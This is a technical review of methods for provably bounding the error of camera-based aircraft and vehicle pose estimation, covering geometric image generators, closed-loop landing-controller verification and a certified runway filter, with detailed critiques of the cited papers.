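# Geometric Models of Known Objects as a Basis for Verifiable Camera-Based Pose Estimation

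## Estimating position from a camera image, and what a guarantee would have to say

Camera-based pose estimation means working out from an image where a camera is and which way it points. The pose consists of six numbers: three coordinates for position and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) for orientation. The task is much easier when the image contains an object of known shape and size, because the object's apparent shape and size depend on the camera's distance and viewing angle. Runways are suitable because the International Civil Aviation Organization and, in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration publish standards for the white stripes and digits at the start of a runway. The designer of a landing system can therefore know the dimensions of these markings before the flight. Road vehicles can use traffic signs in the same way.

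Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) define a range of aircraft poses for the landing task in *LARD 2.0*, a data set of runway images. The range extends from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. Within it, the aircraft may lie up to 3° to either side of the centreline and between 1.8° and 5.2° above the ground, with a roll of up to 30° at the far end and 10° at the near end. A bounded set of poses like this is called a pose region. The images are 1,024 pixels square with a 60° field of view, so a runway 45 m wide is about 7 pixels across at the far end and about 140 at the near end. In the architecture they adopt, a neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the corners inside the box, and a final stage, which needs no learning, computes the pose from the corners. An error in either of the first two stages carries through to the pose, and good average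 accuracy on test images does not limit the size of that error.

### From pose to pixels

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) calls the object of known shape the target and describes it as a set of convex polygons in one plane. Together, the polygons can form a non-convex shape, as in the paper's stop sign, which takes eight. Everything else in the scene is called clutter. The method uses a binary image, in which each pixel is 1 or 0. Without clutter or noise, the target covers exactly the pixels with value 1.

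The pinhole camera is a model in which all light passes through a single point. It maps a corner of the target to a pixel in four steps.

1. Rotate and translate. A corner v, in coordinates fixed to the target, becomes Rv + T in coordinates fixed to the camera. R is the 3 × 3 rotation matrix built from the three angles, and T is the vector (x, y, z).
2. Multiply the result (X, Y, Z) by the camera matrix K, whose rows are (f, 0, w/2), (0, f, h/2) and (0, 0, 1). Here f is the focal length in pixels, and w and h are the width and height of the image.
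3. Divide the first two entries by the third, which is the depth Z. This leaves fX/Z + w/2 and fY/Z + h/2.
4. Round both numbers to whole pixels.

The model then sets to 1 every pixel inside the outline that a polygon's projected corners form, and merges the polygons into one image.

Rotation order differs between papers, which matters when comparing their angles. Santa Cruz and colleagues apply roll first and yaw last, while Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use the opposite order. In both papers, T, read literally, is the position of the target's origin measured from the camera, and the camera's position measured from the target is −RᵀT.

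Both groups test on a warning sign for slow vehicles. Santa Cruz and colleagues give its size as 14 by 16 inches, and we take the height to be 14 inches, or 356 mm. Their camera has an 8 mm lens and pixels 15 micrometres wide, so f = 8/0.015 = 533 pixels, and its images measure 640 by 480 pixels. If the sign is face-on, centred and 1 m away, its highest point has camera coordinates (0, 178, 1000) in millimetres. Multiplying by K gives (320000, 334933, 1000), dividing by depth gives (320, 334.9), and rounding gives row 335. The lowest point lands on row 145, so the sign is 190 pixels high in the image. The short formula fH/Z = 533 × 356/1000 also gives about 190.

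Pose estimation reverses this calculation, and its result is sensitive to small changes in the image. In the example, one pixel of height corresponds to about 5 mm of distance at 1 m and about 12 mm at 1.5 m. For the 45 m runway seen from 6,000 m, one pixel of width corresponds to roughly 900 m of distance. Height alone does not determine the distance, because tilting the sign back by 10° shortens its image to 187 pixels, and so does moving it 14 mm further away. The width distinguishes the two cases, so an estimator has to use the whole shape. Because of rounding, slightly different poses can also produce exactly the same binary image. No method can tell these poses apart from that image alone, so a guarantee can at most limit the error.

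For real images, both groups use an event camera, in which each pixel works independently and reports only changes in its own brightness. When a white stripe drifts across the sensor, only the pixels under its edges report events, because the brightness under its middle stays constant. Santa Cruz and colleagues collect the events over windows of 100 milliseconds, average ten of the resulting frames, convert the average to zeros and ones with an automatic threshold, and delete small specks. If the windows do not overlap, ten of them span a second, in which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 70 m. Some wrong pixels remain after this cleaning, so each group fixes a noise budget, the largest number of wrong pixels its guarantee tolerates. *Perception with Guarantees* also assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges, on the grounds that event cameras detect edges reliably.

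### Why a robustness proof does not bound the pose error

Most proofs about vision networks have been proofs of local robustness. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the standard form. For a given image c that the network classifies as a dog, the precondition is that an image x is slightly brighter or darker than c, and the postcondition is that the network also classifies x as a dog. For a pose estimator, the equivalent property would be that small changes to the pixels of a given image never move the estimate by more than some amount.

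This condition requires only that the estimate stay constant, and a constant estimate can be wrong. For example, a network that outputs "1 metre" for every image satisfies the condition.

Such a proof also covers the wrong neighbourhood. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image-classification problems in which each pixel may change by between 1/255 and 8/255 of its range. If the sign moves from 1 m to 1.05 m, its height drops from 190 to 181 pixels, and the pixels along its border change by their full range, from 1 to 0. The neighbourhood around the first image therefore contains no image of the sign from any distinguishable pose. If every pixel could change by its full range, the neighbourhood would include every binary image, even a blank one. Limiting the number of changed pixels, as a noise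 budget does, gives a more sensible neighbourhood, but it still contains far more images that the camera could never take than images it could take from nearby poses.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, pointed out that robustness is local because it concerns one given image, and that in practice people check it on a finite list of images. They asked how to quantify over all real-life images instead. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, raised a sharper objection for systems that measure something, which is that a robustness proof does not link the physical arrangement of camera and object to the correctness of the output. Six years later, *Perception with Guarantees* still described local robustness as the only property that anyone could verify for learned pose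 estimators.

The missing piece is a function g that takes a pose and returns the image the camera would record there. With g in hand, the desired property is easy to write down. If N is the estimator and Ξ the pose region, then for every pose ξ in Ξ,

‖N(g(ξ)) − ξ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the error. Since a pose combines a position in millimetres with an orientation in degrees, measuring that size requires either a weighting between the two or a separate ε for each.

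One can either derive g from the pinhole equations and the target's measurements, as Santa Cruz and colleagues do with their geometric generative model, or train a network on pictures labelled with the state that produced them, as Serrano and colleagues do. A proof based on a learned g holds only for the images that the network generates, and whether a real camera would record the same images remains an empirical question. A derived g replaces that question with narrower ones about the camera's calibration, the target's dimensions and the number of wrong pixels, which an engineer can check separately. However, it does not account for worn paint, fog or shadows unless someone models them or their effects fit within the noise budget.

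Either kind of g also has the practical benefit of reducing the number of input dimensions. A 640 by 480 pixel image has 307,200 dimensions, while a pose has six. Serrano and colleagues chose their method partly because proof tools work much better with a few input dimensions than with thousands.

### Reasoning about infinitely many poses

Any pose region larger than a single point contains infinitely many poses, so it is impossible to test them all one by one. A few tools avoid this problem, and the sign can illustrate most of them. Let its distance vary between 0.9 m and 1.1 m.

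The reachable set of a function is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. For the height of the sign before rounding, the reachable set is the interval from 172.6 to 211.0 pixels. For the full generator, it is a finite set of binary images, because a finite grid of zeros and ones allows only finitely many pictures.

Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation, so the usual substitute is an over-approximation, a set that is sure to contain the true one but may be larger. An appendix to *Perception with Guarantees* gives an example using the sine function, which appears in every rotation matrix. For an angle x between 30° and 90°, the sine lies between 0.5 and 1. The appendix replaces the sine with the straight line 0.4851x + 0.2981 (x in radians) and adds a margin of 0.0602 on either side to cover the largest gap between the line and the curve. The resulting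 interval, from about 0.49 to 1.12, contains every value the sine takes over this range, along with some values above 1 that no sine can take. Any property that holds for the whole larger set therefore holds for the true one. If the property fails somewhere in the larger set, the failure may be real or may lie only in the excess. The usual remedy is to divide the pose region into smaller cells and compute again, because the line fits the sine better over a shorter range of angles.

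A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Between 0.9 m and 1.1 m, the unrounded height of the sign changes fastest at the near end, by 234 pixels per metre. Computing the height at 20 mm intervals takes eleven calculations and puts every distance in the range within 10 mm of a computed one, so the height at any distance is within 2.3 pixels of a computed height. This method fails for functions that jump, and step 4 of the projection introduces jumps because at certain distances an arbitrarily small movement flips a pixel from 0 to 1. Although the corner positions before rounding have a Lipschitz constant, the binary image as a function of a continuously varying pose has none, so any proof that relies on such a constant for the rounded image needs a further argument.

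A network verifier is a program that checks whether any input in a given set makes a trained network's output break a given condition. It proves that no such input exists, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Serrano and colleagues combined their learned image generator with a small network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking, and ran a verifier on the combination. They divided the range of distances and yaw angles into 400 cells and checked whether the estimate stays within 0.25 m of the true distance for every state in each cell. The verifier proved this for 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56 and left 126 undecided.

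Verifiers have grown much stronger since then. At the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the largest network had 138 million parameters. That size is a poor guide to what a verifier could do for pose estimation, because some of the problems on that network change only one pixel of the input. Verifiers also have faults. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every operation. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. Until tools do so, anyone who uses a certified bound has to trust the verifier's code as well as the mathematics.

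### Every pose, or most images

The inequality above is a deterministic guarantee. It must hold for every pose in the region, regardless of how often the pose occurs or whether it appeared in the training data. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the error for an image drawn from a certain distribution stays below ε with a probability of, for example, 95 per cent.

Most current work on runway images is probabilistic. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) assigns an uncertainty to each runway corner a network detects, and converts these uncertainties into an ellipsoid meant to contain the aircraft's position with 95 per cent probability. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) trains a network to predict its own uncertainty, calibrates that uncertainty against data, and adds a test that rejects faulty outputs in flight.

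Conformal prediction is a common way to turn such estimates into a formal statement. The method computes the estimator's error on, for example, 1,000 labelled images that played no part in training, and sorts the errors. If the next image comes from the same source as those 1,000, its error is at most the 951st smallest with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The bound therefore covers new images, but only if they come from the same distribution, and a new airport or an unusual cloud layer can break that condition without any visible sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues contrast their own bound with ordinary machine-learning bounds, which they describe as covering only the training samples, but that description does not fit conformal bounds. Conformal methods are also used in formal verification tools. NNV, a verifier in the 2026 competition, has a conformal mode that scales to larger networks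 but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The usefulness of a bound that holds for 95 per cent of images depends on how its failures are distributed. At 25 frames a second, the bound would fail for more than one frame a second on average. If the failures were scattered, a filter could smooth them out. But successive frames of one approach look much alike, so the bound could fail for nearly every frame of a particular landing.

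Deterministic bounds avoid this problem, but the worst pose in the region sets the bound, which may then be too wide for landing an aircraft. The bound also holds only if its assumptions are true. Santa Cruz and colleagues assume that the target is fully visible and that the number of wrong pixels stays within the noise budget, and they name a large obstruction and a general change in lighting as cases that fall outside that budget. Only data from real flights can show how often real images satisfy these assumptions.

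## A landing controller checked through a camera written as a neural network

The first system in this line of work does not estimate pose at all. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, start from a finished neural network that steers an aircraft towards a runway using camera images, and try to prove that the resulting flight is safe. The safety of a steering command depends on where the aircraft is, and its next position depends on the command. A proof therefore has to follow the whole loop:

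ξ(t+1) = f(ξ(t), K(g(ξ(t)))).

Here ξ(t) is the aircraft's state at step t, g is again the map from state to image, K is the controller that turns the image into a command, and f contains the equations of motion. Network verifiers could already handle K, and flight mechanics supplies f, but g was missing. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes the same gap. In 2022 the usual remedy was an approximate model of the vision system. Santa Cruz and Shoukry objected that researchers had tested these approximations only on samples. They proposed to keep using machine learning to design the controller, but to use the older geometric theory of cameras for the proof.

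### The runway edges as a network

The state consists of the pitch angle θ, the sideways position x, the height y and the distance z along the runway. The target is the runway's two long edges, line segments 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. The camera produces a binary image of q × q pixels.

To use existing verifiers, Santa Cruz and Shoukry needed g in the form of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max{x, 0}. Such a network computes only piecewise-linear functions, whereas the pinhole projection divides by depth. They therefore leave the division outside the network and describe the aircraft's state by the pixel coordinates of an edge's two endpoints. For an edge at sideways position X, with the runway starting at z = 0 and a focal length of F pixels, the new coordinates are

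ζ₁ = q/2 + F(X + x)/z

ζ₂ = q/2 − Fy/z

ζ₃ = q/2 + F(X + x)/(3000 cos θ + z)

ζ₄ = q/2 − F(3000 sin θ + y)/(3000 cos θ + z).

The paper states without proof that this change of coordinates is reversible, but the argument is short. Dividing ζ₁ − q/2 by ζ₃ − q/2 cancels F(X + x) and leaves 1 + 3000 cos θ/z. The vertical coordinates then give 3000 sin θ/z. These two values determine θ and z, after which x and y follow. If the aircraft is exactly in line with the edge, the argument fails because both horizontal offsets are zero, and the missing information has to come from the other edge.

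The network now has to decide which pixels the line between the two endpoints passes through. It checks whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so for a pixel side from A to B the network computes four numbers:

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

O₂ = the same with ζ₃ and ζ₄ in place of ζ₁ and ζ₂

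O₃ = −ζ₁A_y + ζ₂A_x + ζ₃A_y − ζ₄A_x + ζ₅

O₄ = the same with B in place of A.

The signs of O₁ and O₂ show on which side of AB each end of the runway edge lies, and the signs of O₃ and O₄ show on which side of the runway edge A and B each lie. A pixel's corners have fixed coordinates, so all four expressions are linear except for one product, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. The network receives this product, computed beforehand, as a fifth input, ζ₅.

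Suppose the runway edge runs from (5.2, 4) to (5.8, 8) and the pixel side from (5, 5) to (6, 5). Then O₁ = −1, O₂ = 3, O₃ = 1.4 and O₄ = −2.6. O₁ and O₂ have opposite signs, as do O₃ and O₄, so the segments cross. To compare signs, the network uses |a| + |b| − |a + b|, which is positive when a and b have opposite signs and zero otherwise. It equals 2 for the first pair and 2.8 for the second. The smaller value is positive only if both pairs differ in sign. Absolute values and minima are both easy to build from ReLUs.

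The full test needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge. That is 17,408 units per edge for a 16 by 16 image and about 21 million for the 640 by 480 images used in the group's later experiments.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. That cannot be strictly true, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, while a pixel in a binary image jumps between 0 and 1. In the example, the output is 2, and it would shrink gradually to 0 if the runway edge slid off the end of the pixel side. The controller in the proof therefore receives images whose lit pixels vary in brightness, whereas every pixel in the camera model is 0 or 1. A runway edge that lies entirely inside one pixel crosses none of that pixel's sides, so it disappears.

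### From one network to a list of queries

Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a single network that maps the five endpoint numbers to a steering command. A verifier can then check sets of aircraft states instead of sets of pixels. However, each check covers only one pass through the network, and a landing takes many. Santa Cruz and Shoukry extend the check to a whole landing in four steps.

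1. Divide the space of endpoint coordinates into cells.
2. Build a finite-state machine with one state per cell. Cell i leads to cell j if an aircraft that starts at the centre of i and obeys the controller could be in j one time step later. A margin around the predicted position accounts for aircraft that start elsewhere in the cell. The margin grows with the size of the cell and with μ, the amount by which the command may vary within it.
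3. Start with a small μ and let a model checker, a program that explores all paths through the machine, test the desired property. Raise μ until the property fails, and keep the largest value that passed.
4. For each cell, ask the network verifier whether the command stays within that μ of the command at the cell's centre.

The backward order avoids computing the command's true variation, for which existing tools give only very loose upper bounds. Step 4 uses local robustness queries, which do not bound the error of a pose estimator. They are adequate here because the neighbourhood consists of aircraft states and step 3 has established how much variation the flight can tolerate.

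The property can be any statement in a standard temporal logic. The paper gives a safety example, that the aircraft never passes the 3,000 m mark, and a progress example, that height and pitch eventually both reach zero. The method is sound but not complete, so a failed query may result from a loose margin rather than a dangerous controller. The printed algorithm also mistakenly overwrites its verdict at every cell, so it would return only the last cell's result.

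### The experiment

The simulated aircraft flies towards the runway at a constant 25 m/s, and the controller sets its pitch rate every 0.1 seconds. The camera has 16 by 16 pixels and a focal length of 400 mm. The controller has two fully connected layers of 128 units and was trained to imitate recorded trajectories from various starting points. The state region covers ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ from 0 to 16 pixels each and is divided into 16³ = 4,096 cells.

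The evaluation covered one safety property and no progress property. The aircraft must never reach an unsafe state with z = 800 m, a height of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian, or 57°. The model checker checked 20 steps ahead, or two seconds and 50 m of flight. The experiments used seven values of μ from 0.1 to 1.1, and 1.1 was chosen. Building and checking the machine took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 for the largest.

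The verifier PeregriNN ran the queries on a desktop-class processor with 50 GB of memory and took 76 seconds per cell on average. The paper reports that the controller satisfied the property. It gives running times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, which together make up at most 15 per cent of the grid. At the same speed, all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days.

The experiment shows that the components work together in software, but it is weak evidence about the landing. With μ = 1.1, the commanded pitch rate at any point in a cell may differ from the rate at the centre by up to 63° per second, so the queries are easy to pass. The finite-state machine is also very loose. For a cell one pixel wide, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 2.7 pixels in every direction at each step, even without the contribution from μ. Over 20 steps this is enough to cross the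 16-pixel grid several times, so the machine can rule out almost none of the grid's cells.

The property may have passed only because the unsafe state lies outside the grid. The paper gives no sensor size, but its formulas place the start of the runway 100 mm from the centre of the image in that state, which is off the edge of any sensor less than 200 mm high.

The choice of coordinates also means that the grid barely resolves pitch, the quantity the controller directly changes. The grid leaves out ζ₄, the only one of the four coordinates that depends on sin θ. Pitch enters the other three only through cos θ, which is the same for equal nose-up and nose-down angles. At z = 1,000 m, changing the pitch from level to 45° moves ζ₃ by less than 0.6 pixels, so a single cell can contain nearly all of that range.

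### What the proof covers

Even with a finer grid and every cell checked, the theorem would apply only to a scene made of two line segments, an ideal black-and-white camera and an aircraft with constant speed and heading. This setting has no clutter, wrong pixels, roll, yaw or wind. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list image noise, uncertainty about the camera and wind as future work, and they note that more pixels make the method harder to scale.

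As printed, the camera model and the equations of motion also define x, y and z differently. The formulas for ζ₁ and ζ₂ contain no θ, because they take x, y and z to be the position of the runway's start along the camera's own axes. The equations of motion treat y and z as height and distance along the runway's axes. If a real aircraft lowers its nose by 10° without moving, a runway threshold at the centre of the image shifts upwards by about 18 per cent of the focal length, but in the model it stays where it is. The printed equations also increase z at every step, although z falls from 1,000 m to 5 m in the landing that the paper illustrates. The sign may be a slip in the text, but the confusion of axes affects what a proof would mean. Someone therefore has to check the derivation as well as the camera's calibration and the target's dimensions.

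In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) contrast this approach's formal guarantee with methods based on learned generators, but note that the approach allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a translation. Their own method moves several objects in a scene independently and handles colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, though only in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

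Closed-loop proofs also now cover much longer runs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a car's emergency braking over 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, with greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. The analysis settled all 10,000 cells, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 containing a trajectory that violates the safety condition, and took 1,043 GPU-hours. However, the images come from a learned generator.

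*NNLander-VeriF* checks a finished controller but does not estimate the aircraft's position. When a query fails, it does not suggest a correction, so the designer has to retrain the controller or refine the cells. The image generator proved more useful than the closed-loop verification built around it. A year later, *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023), by the same two authors, used the generator to build a filter that replaces wrong position estimates during flight. Santa Cruz and colleagues have since extended the generator from line segments to polygons and from four state variables to all six pose variables.

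## A runway filter that overrules unverified estimates

Many landing systems will contain a vision network that is too large or too opaque to verify. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's 2023 filter leaves such a network unchanged and uses the runway's geometry to limit which of its estimates the system accepts. The filter receives a binary image that contains the runway and some clutter. It divides the region of possible aircraft states into cells, works out which cell the aircraft is in, and erases everything in the image except the runway. The unverified network then estimates the state from the cleaned image. The system reports this estimate if it lies in the cell, and otherwise reports the centre of the cell.

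### From a cell to a mask

For each cell, the filter needs a mask, the set of pixels that the runway could occupy from some state in that cell. Multiplying the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, removes everything outside it. If the aircraft is in the cell, the runway remains intact.

As printed, the definition of the mask multiplies together the runway images from all states in the cell. This would keep only the very few pixels that the runway occupies in every image. For the argument to hold, the mask must be the union of the images instead. Santa Cruz and colleagues (2026) define it that way, as a logical OR, and build it by sampling.

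The 2023 filter instead uses the runway-edge-drawing network from Santa Cruz and Shoukry's closed-loop proof and bounds each pixel's brightness over the whole cell. If a pixel's upper bound is zero, the pixel is dark for every state in the cell, and the mask leaves it out. An upper bound that is too high only makes the mask larger than necessary.

The bounds come from mixed monotonicity, a technique from the study of dynamical systems that Meyer (2021) adapted to neural networks in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*. An increasing function takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of an interval, and a correction can extend this approach to functions that sometimes decrease. One of Meyer's examples is the activation function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which falls slightly until x = −1.28 and then rises.

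Suppose x lies between −2 and 1. The function equals −0.24 and 0.73 at the two ends but dips to −0.28 in between, so the end values alone do not bound it. Its slope never drops below −0.091, so adding the straight line 0.091x gives a function that never decreases and therefore takes its extreme values at the ends. It follows that the original function can go beyond its own end values by at most 0.091 times the length of the interval, or 0.27. This gives bounds of −0.24 − 0.27 = −0.51 and 0.73 + 0.27 = 1.00, which are loose but certain to hold. Between 0 and 1 the slope is always positive, so the end values give the exact range without any correction.

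With several inputs, the method evaluates the function at two opposite corners of the input box and adds a correction for each input along which the function's slope may change sign. The slope must be limited, as it is for the edge-drawing network, whose pixels change brightness gradually. Intermediate brightness values are not a problem because the mask depends only on whether the brightness can exceed zero.

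The slope bounds in the paper's appendix, however, are too loose for the filter to erase anything. The appendix bounds the slope of the network's sign comparison, |a| + |b| − |a + b|, by −2 and 2 everywhere. The correction is then positive for every pixel, so every upper bound exceeds zero and the mask keeps the entire image. Tighter bounds are possible in some cells. For example, if a and b stay positive throughout a cell, the expression and its slope are both zero there. A working filter has to compute the slope bounds separately for each cell, as Meyer's algorithm does. The code presumably does so, because the masks in the paper's figures keep only parts of the image.

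### Testing what remains

The mask of a wrong cell may let through clutter or a piece of the runway, so a second test checks whether the pixels left after masking form a runway edge that the cell could produce.

The test uses the Hough transform, which describes a straight line by two numbers. One is the length ρ of the perpendicular from the image's origin to the line, and the other is the angle φ of that perpendicular. For a runway edge with endpoints (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), they are

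φ = arctan((ζ₁ − ζ₃)/(ζ₄ − ζ₂))

ρ = ζ₁ cos φ + ζ₂ sin φ.

The edge from (5.2, 4) to (5.8, 8), for example, has φ = −8.5° and ρ = 4.55. For each cell, the filter computes the ranges of φ and ρ over all states in the cell, lists the combinations that differ at pixel resolution, and draws a line for each. It then counts the pixels where the masked image differs from each line. The cell matches if any count is zero.

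According to the paper, a cell matches if and only if some state in it would produce the remaining image. The test is weaker than that, because ρ and φ describe an infinite line. Half of the example edge, from (5.5, 6) to (5.8, 8), has the same two values as the whole edge. The test therefore does not check where an edge begins and ends, which is part of the evidence about the aircraft's distance. Also, a line across the whole image cannot agree pixel for pixel with an edge that stops halfway, unless the comparison stops there too.

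### The override rule

Write N for the unverified network, Î for the masked image and C for the matching cell. The final estimate is

N(Î), if N(Î) lies in C

the centre of C, otherwise.

Let δ be the radius of the cell, so that each coordinate differs from the centre by at most δ. An estimate that passes the check may differ from the true state by up to 2δ in each coordinate, whereas the centre differs by at most δ. A system that ignored the network and always reported the centre would therefore have half the worst-case error. The network can improve the typical error but not the guarantee. If the aircraft is just inside the cell's border and the network places it just outside, the rule replaces a nearly perfect estimate with the less accurate centre.

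Santa Cruz and Shoukry compare their filter to a shield, a component that monitors a learned controller and overrides its unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed that a shield can treat the controller as a black box but needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) built a shield for a car that must avoid a fixed obstacle. For each state x of the car, they derive a set R(x) of safe steering commands. The shield leaves commands in R(x) unchanged and replaces any other command with one from R(x). The landing filter follows the same rule, with the cell in place of R(x).

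ShieldNN takes the car's state as an input and assumes it is correct. In a vision-based vehicle, that state must come from an estimator, so a certified filter on perception would supply the reliable state that a controller shield needs. The filter and the shield both depend on a model, and the proof for ShieldNN treats the car as a simplified bicycle. In a driving simulator, the shield reduced collisions by 99.4 to 100 per cent, and the difference between the bicycle model and the simulated car may explain the few that remained.

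*Follow the STARs* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a shield intervenes if and only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. The landing filter does not meet this definition because it also replaces estimates that lie outside the cell but within the permitted error. In a similar lidar project on CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems research, a supervisor overrides a localisation network's output to enforce an error bound.

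### The bound and its two assumptions

In the theorem, δ is measured in pixels, because the cells divide the coordinates of an edge's endpoints in the image. L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from these coordinates back to the aircraft's state. Under two assumptions about clutter, the theorem states that the filter finds the right cell, recovers the runway image exactly and produces an estimate ξ̂ with

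‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ 4Lδ.

The factor of 4 arises because each of the four coordinates is off by at most 2δ, so the distance in pixel coordinates is at most √4 × 2δ = 4δ. Converting this to a distance between states multiplies it by at most L.

For a 45 m runway seen from 6,000 m, L is at least about 900 m per pixel, so cells one pixel wide (δ = 0.5) give a bound of at least about 1,800 m. At 280 m, where one pixel corresponds to about 2 m, the bound would be at least 4 m. Since the theorem uses one L for the whole region, the most distant states determine the bound everywhere. A separate L for each cell would let the bound shrink as the aircraft approaches.

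One assumption is that the clutter does not look like a runway. This can fail at an airport with parallel runways, where the neighbouring runway may match another cell. Two cells then pass the test and the rule does not determine which is correct, so the position estimate can be wrong by the distance between the runways. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that clutter is less likely to resemble a more complex target, but their target is two straight lines, and roads and fences also have straight edges.

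The assumption is also too weak for the proof. It covers the clutter as a whole, but the line test uses only what remains after masking. Suppose the clutter is a taxiway and a building. Together they do not look like a runway, so the assumption holds, but one cell's mask may erase the building and leave two taxiway edges that match a runway.

The true runway can cause the same error if a wrong cell's mask crops it into a shape that cell could produce. The proof shows only that the masked image differs from the true runway image, which does not imply its conclusion that no state in the wrong cell could produce the masked image. In 2026, Santa Cruz and colleagues added the missing condition, that a target seen from one cell through another cell's mask must never look like an image from that other cell. In the 2023 version, two states on either side of a border may also produce identical images,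 so both cells match. This is usually harmless because the aircraft is right next to the chosen cell.

The theorem also assumes that no clutter lies inside the mask of the true cell, which rules out every stray pixel close to the runway. A single such pixel prevents an exact match, so the correct cell fails its test, and usually every other cell fails too. The rule as printed picks the cell with the highest test result, and if all results are zero, standard software returns the first cell on the list. The filter may then replace a correct estimate with the centre of an arbitrary cell, and the system attaches a certified bound to it.

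The rule cannot report that it found no runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise a method by Talak, Peng and Carlone, which estimates an object's pose from a point cloud, for failing to certify some poses, but in a landing system, withholding an answer would be safer than certifying a wrong one.

Missing pixels have the same effect as stray ones. The theorem models the image as the runway plus clutter, so it implicitly assumes that worn paint or an obstacle never hides part of an edge. Ladner and colleagues state their corresponding assumption explicitly. Smaller cells would tighten the bound, and their narrower masks would leave less room for stray pixels. But halving their width in all four coordinates produces sixteen times as many cells.

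### The test with a miniature runway

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter on a model runway whose two edges were 0.3 m long and 0.2 m apart. A 640 by 480 pixel event camera recorded 1,320 frames at 25 per second, while a motion-capture system tracked markers on the camera to measure its true position. They describe the recording as several minutes long, but 1,320 frames at that rate last only about 53 seconds.

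The tested region covers heights from 0.8 to 1 m, distances from 1.6 to 1.8 m and pitch angles from 0.5 to 0.7 radians (29° to 40°). The sideways position is fixed at zero, and the model has no roll or yaw. Dividing each of the three ranges into three steps gives 27 cells. Preparing the filter took about 20 minutes per cell on a laptop-class processor, or nine hours for all 27. At that speed, covering a cubic metre of positions in steps of 0.1 m, with three pitch steps at each position, would require 3,000 cells and six weeks of computing.

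The geometry also differs from that of a normal landing. If the model represents a runway 40 m wide, its scale is 1:200 and the camera is the equivalent of 320 to 360 m away and 160 to 200 m high. The line from the runway to the camera rises at 24° to 32°, compared with 1.8° to 5.2° in the landing region that Bougacha and colleagues define.

The paper gives estimation errors for two of the 1,320 frames, 0.0777 and 0.045, without units. The numbers presumably combine metres and radians. For comparison, if the states were spread evenly over the tested region, always reporting its midpoint would give an average error of about 0.096 and a maximum of 0.173. The paper does not report how often the filter chose the right cell in the other frames.

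The paper says that both errors lie below 4Lδ and that δ = 0.1, but it gives no value for L or for the bound. If δ is a tenth of a pixel, as in the theorem, the 27 cells together span less than one pixel in each direction. The experiment, however, divides the ranges of height, distance and pitch directly. Cells defined in those variables need no conversion, so L would be 1 and the bound 0.4. That bound would provide no information, because no two states in the tested region are more than 0.35 apart.

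The two frames do not demonstrate the override either, because the filter overruled neither estimate. Off-the-shelf algorithms produced both estimates from the masked image. The paper accepts them because their errors are below the bound, but calculating those errors requires the motion-capture data. An aircraft in flight could only check whether the estimate lies in the selected cell.

The experiment also selects the cell with the smallest mismatch, whereas the theorem requires a mismatch of zero. This is sensible for real frames, which contain stray pixels, but the proof does not cover it. Some cell always has the smallest mismatch, so this rule selects one even when no runway is in view. A proof for this version would have to show that a limited number of wrong pixels can never give a distant cell a smaller mismatch than the right one.

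The printed projection formulas also cannot be the ones that produced these results. For a height of 0.9 m and a distance of 1.7 m, the middle of the tested region, they place the start of the runway 533 × 0.9/1.7 = 282 pixels above or below the centre of the image, which extends only 240 pixels in either direction. The formulas mix up the camera's axes with the runway's, the same error as in the closed-loop proof. When the two sets of axes are kept separate, the start of the runway appears about 60 pixels from the centre for a camera pitched down by 0.6 radians. The code presumably uses a correct version of the formulas.

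Santa Cruz and Shoukry also ran a standard Hough line detector on one of the two frames, without masks or limits on ρ and φ. It found several false lines among the clutter, while their filter isolated the runway. The comparison suggests that knowing roughly where the camera is helps reject false lines. Measuring how much the masks contribute would require giving the standard detector the same limits.

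## An estimator trained on a geometric generative model, with an error bound

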